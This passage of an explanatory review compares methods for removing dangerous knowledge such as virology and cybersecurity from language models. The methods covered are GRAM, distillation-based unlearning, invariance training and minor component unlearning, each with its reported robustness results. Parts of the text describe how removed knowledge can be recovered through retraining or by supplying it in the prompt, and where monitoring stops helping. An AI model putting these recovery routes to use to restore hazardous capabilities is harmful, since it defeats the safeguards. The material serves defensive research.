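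Roland and colleagues score each model by its compute ratio. A ratio of 0.5 means that the model predicts a kind of text as well as an ordinary model did halfway through training. The table shows the results for the children's stories, which have four removable topics, such as alien encounters. The last column gives the score after 75 steps of further training on 128 text samples from each removed topic.

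| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA on a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The scores for removed topics look high because a story about aliens consists mostly of ordinary words, so the important comparison is with the filtered models. GRAM came within 0.02 of them in every column. MaxEnt, which trains a finished model to give near-random predictions on the forget set, lost almost all of its effect after a little more training.

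The more realistic test used a model with 800 million weights and four kinds of specialised text: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. GRAM again came close to matching filtering, with a fifth of the training computation. But LoRA, a much simpler method, did about as well. With LoRA, the developer trains a model on filtered text and then adds a small, detachable set of weights for each subject.

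GRAM had two advantages over LoRA. A GRAM model was as good at virology with all four modules on as with the virology module alone, whereas adding several LoRA sets together made the model worse at everything tested. GRAM also worked better when labels were missing. When Roland and colleagues removed half the labels at random, the compute ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with either filtering or LoRA. For this test, they changed the sizes of GRAM's modules, and the filter kept all the unlabelled text. A cautious developer might delete doubtful documents instead, but the model would lose some general knowledge.

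Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size. The score for removed subjects, measured relative to an ordinary model of the same size, fell as the models grew, but they note that the larger models were still better at those subjects in absolute terms than the smaller ones. They trained only one model per method at the two largest sizes.

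The larger models also resisted further training better, but the test became easier to withstand as the models grew, because the retraining always used about half a million tokens per subject. That is about a fifth of the text the ordinary model had seen on a subject at the smallest size, and about a five-hundredth at the largest. It is also far less than the 92 million tokens used in the SGTM experiment. Roland and colleagues expect that someone with much more data could partly restore the knowledge, as with a filtered model.

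GRAM could avoid some of the harm from repeated correction, because switching off another module doesn't change any weights that the model still uses. In a version with 20 removable story topics, performance on general stories was about the same as with four, although the model retained slightly more of the removed topics. But every module has to exist before pretraining begins, so GRAM can't handle a deletion request that nobody foresaw.

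Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* (2026) describes the results as preliminary. The company has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will. Nobody yet knows how well the separation survives the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. That training uses conversations on every subject, so it might store in the shared weights some of the knowledge meant for the modules.

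### Copying the behaviour into a fresh model

In distillation, a new model, the student, learns to imitate the output probabilities of an existing one, the teacher. Developers often use it to make smaller, cheaper models. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) used it to make unlearning last. The researchers applied unlearning to a skill in the teacher, then trained a student with random starting weights to imitate the teacher. The teacher may still hold the skill in its weights after unlearning, but the student learns only from the teacher's outputs, where the skill no longer shows.

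The experiments used models trained on English and Korean and models that could do arithmetic, with gradient difference, MaxEnt and RMU as the unlearning methods. The student trained on the same text as the original model, including the Korean, but it learned to match the teacher's poor predictions of the Korean sentences. The students kept the wanted abilities and were much harder to retrain on the removed ones than their teachers were.

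Starting the student from random weights probably matters. In the experiments on subliminal learning, hidden traits passed between models mainly when both began from the same weights. A student that starts from scratch doesn't share its teacher's starting weights, so it is less likely to acquire the teacher's hidden traits.

The drawback is cost, since these students trained for as many steps as the original models. Lee, Foote and colleagues therefore also tried a cheaper version, called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model instead of discarding it. If θ_u stands for its weights, the student starts from roughly

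(1 − α)·θ_u + α·noise,

and then learns to imitate the undamaged copy. With α near 0, the student needs little repair but keeps most of what the teacher hides. With α near 1, it is almost a fresh model and needs almost as much training as one. A developer can thus choose how much computation to spend on a more lasting removal. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted retraining about as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computation, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining text.

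That is still a large share of a pretraining run, and most of the evidence comes from small models with skills that are easy to separate, such as Korean. But a company that already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one would need little extra work to unlearn dangerous knowledge first.

### Making unlearning harder to undo

The cheapest option is to change the unlearning itself. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025), presented at ICML, addresses the problem that training on an unrelated task can bring knowledge back. It borrows from invariant risk minimisation, a technique for finding solutions that work in several settings at once. In its usual form, this adds a penalty to the loss:

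Loss = Loss_unlearn + λ · ‖∇_w Loss_task(w)‖², evaluated at w = 1.

Here w is a multiplier applied to the model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is small when the loss on the other task hardly changes as w moves away from 1. The unlearned model is then already close to a point where training on that task would stop changing the weights, so later training on it is less likely to move them back.

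Including just one unrelated task in the penalty helped protect against others that the method had not seen. On WMDP, the method was on average 23% more robust than RMU across six fine-tuning tasks, with no loss of accuracy on those tasks. That average could include a task on which much of the knowledge returned, and accidental recovery is a milder test than deliberate training on the removed subject.

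Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, used the stricter test of retraining on related facts that Deeb and Roger had devised. They began by asking why unlearning is so easy to reverse. A model's activations vary a lot along a few directions, which many texts share, and only slightly along the many others, called minor components. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mostly changes activations along the shared directions, and that retraining often reverses more than 90% of this change. In a simplified mathematical model, the share of the change that retraining reverses along direction k is about

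1 − exp(−c·σₖ²·T),

where σₖ² is how much the activations vary along that direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. Suppose retraining has reversed 95% of the change along a shared direction. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it has reversed only about 3%.

Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the shared directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss:

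P(h) = h − Σₖ ⟨h, vₖ⟩ vₖ,

where the v's are the directions to remove. The loss then mainly rewards changes along the minor components. The table shows accuracy on held-back facts after retraining Llama-3.1-8B on the others. "MLP breaking" pushes the outputs of the neuron blocks away from their original directions. CIR, which Filip Sondej and Yushi Yang published in 2025, removes the dominant directions from the gradients.

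| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Dates of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, not retrained | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| RMU | 54.6% | 49.8% | 64.3% |
| RMU + MCU | 53.9% | 48.7% | 54.9% |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 37.2% | 29.7% | 39.4% |
| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 31.6% | 26.4% | 30.9% |

The accuracy in the last row is not far above guessing, which is very good. The model kept nearly all of its general knowledge, with MMLU falling from 65.1% to between 63.8% and 64.7%. But MCU did little for RMU except on the dates, and CIR alone produced most of the improvement in the table. Removing random directions instead of the shared ones gave 37.6% on cybersecurity, about the same as not using MCU, which supports the explanation. MCU also improved results on Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B.

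This test can miss facts that are suppressed separately. This is a particular concern for MCU because Xiao and colleagues describe the minor components as holding information specific to individual examples. If MCU suppresses each fact along its own direction, retraining on other facts might not recover a fact that is still in the weights. The low scores are therefore strong evidence that the facts are harder to recover, but weaker evidence that they are gone. Xiao and colleagues also leave jailbreaks for later work.

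The results for invariance training and MCU come from the groups that devised them, and Xiao and colleagues did not include invariance training in their comparison. Independent tests can give different results. Another group had proposed making unlearning last with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights where small changes hardly affect the loss, but Xiao and colleagues found its benefits small and inconsistent. CIR, also devised by other researchers, did much better in the same comparison. Storing knowledge in removable weights has broader support, since three papers report absorption, but Alex Cloud is an author of all three.

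### Choosing between the methods

The table lists these methods alongside data filtering. The amounts of further training are not directly comparable because the researchers used different subjects and measures of recovery.

| Method | When to decide | Main cost | Further training it resisted | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Before pretraining | One training run per version | Up to 305 million tokens on the missing subject | 6.9 billion weights |
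| SGTM | Before pretraining | General learning 5–6% slower | As much as strict filtering; recovered after 92 million tokens | 254 million |
| GRAM | Before pretraining, with switches afterwards | More weights and a complicated training run | About 0.5 million tokens per subject | 5 billion |
| Distillation after unlearning | After pretraining | 60% to 100% of a new training run | Retraining on the removed skill | Mostly below 1 billion |
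| Invariance training | After pretraining | An extra penalty during unlearning | Six unrelated tasks | About 7 billion |
| MCU with CIR | After pretraining | About 1 point on MMLU | Retraining on related facts | 9 billion |

The best-supported options require planning ahead. Filtering has withstood the most training, and GRAM or LoRA would make sense if some users need the restricted subject. For a finished model, distillation has the clearest reason to work, because the student never receives the old weights. MCU with CIR takes far less compute and would be more practical for frequent requests if outside tests confirm its results, but its experiments did not cover long sequences of deletions.

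### When the model can find the knowledge again

Even a perfect removal affects only what the weights contain. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues argued that unlearning can't control what a capable model does, because a user can put the missing information in the prompt. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* used such information well. A stronger model might work out the missing facts from ordinary biology and chemistry without being given them.

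Shilov and colleagues accept that SGTM would probably have the same weakness as filtering, and they present it as one of several layers of protection. The same objection came up on the forum LessWrong, where Roland and colleagues presented GRAM. The reply was that removal is still useful, because a company that runs its own model can watch for dangerous material in the prompt and intervene before the model answers. Making the model read millions of tokens of virology also costs an attacker more than asking a model that already knows the subject.

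This is a reasonable answer for a model behind a company's own service, but it explicitly covers only information in the prompt. If a model can derive the knowledge by itself, the company would also have to monitor the model's reasoning and answers. Monitoring doesn't help once the weights are public. The remaining protection is then the difficulty of finding the right text, which decreases as models need less of it.
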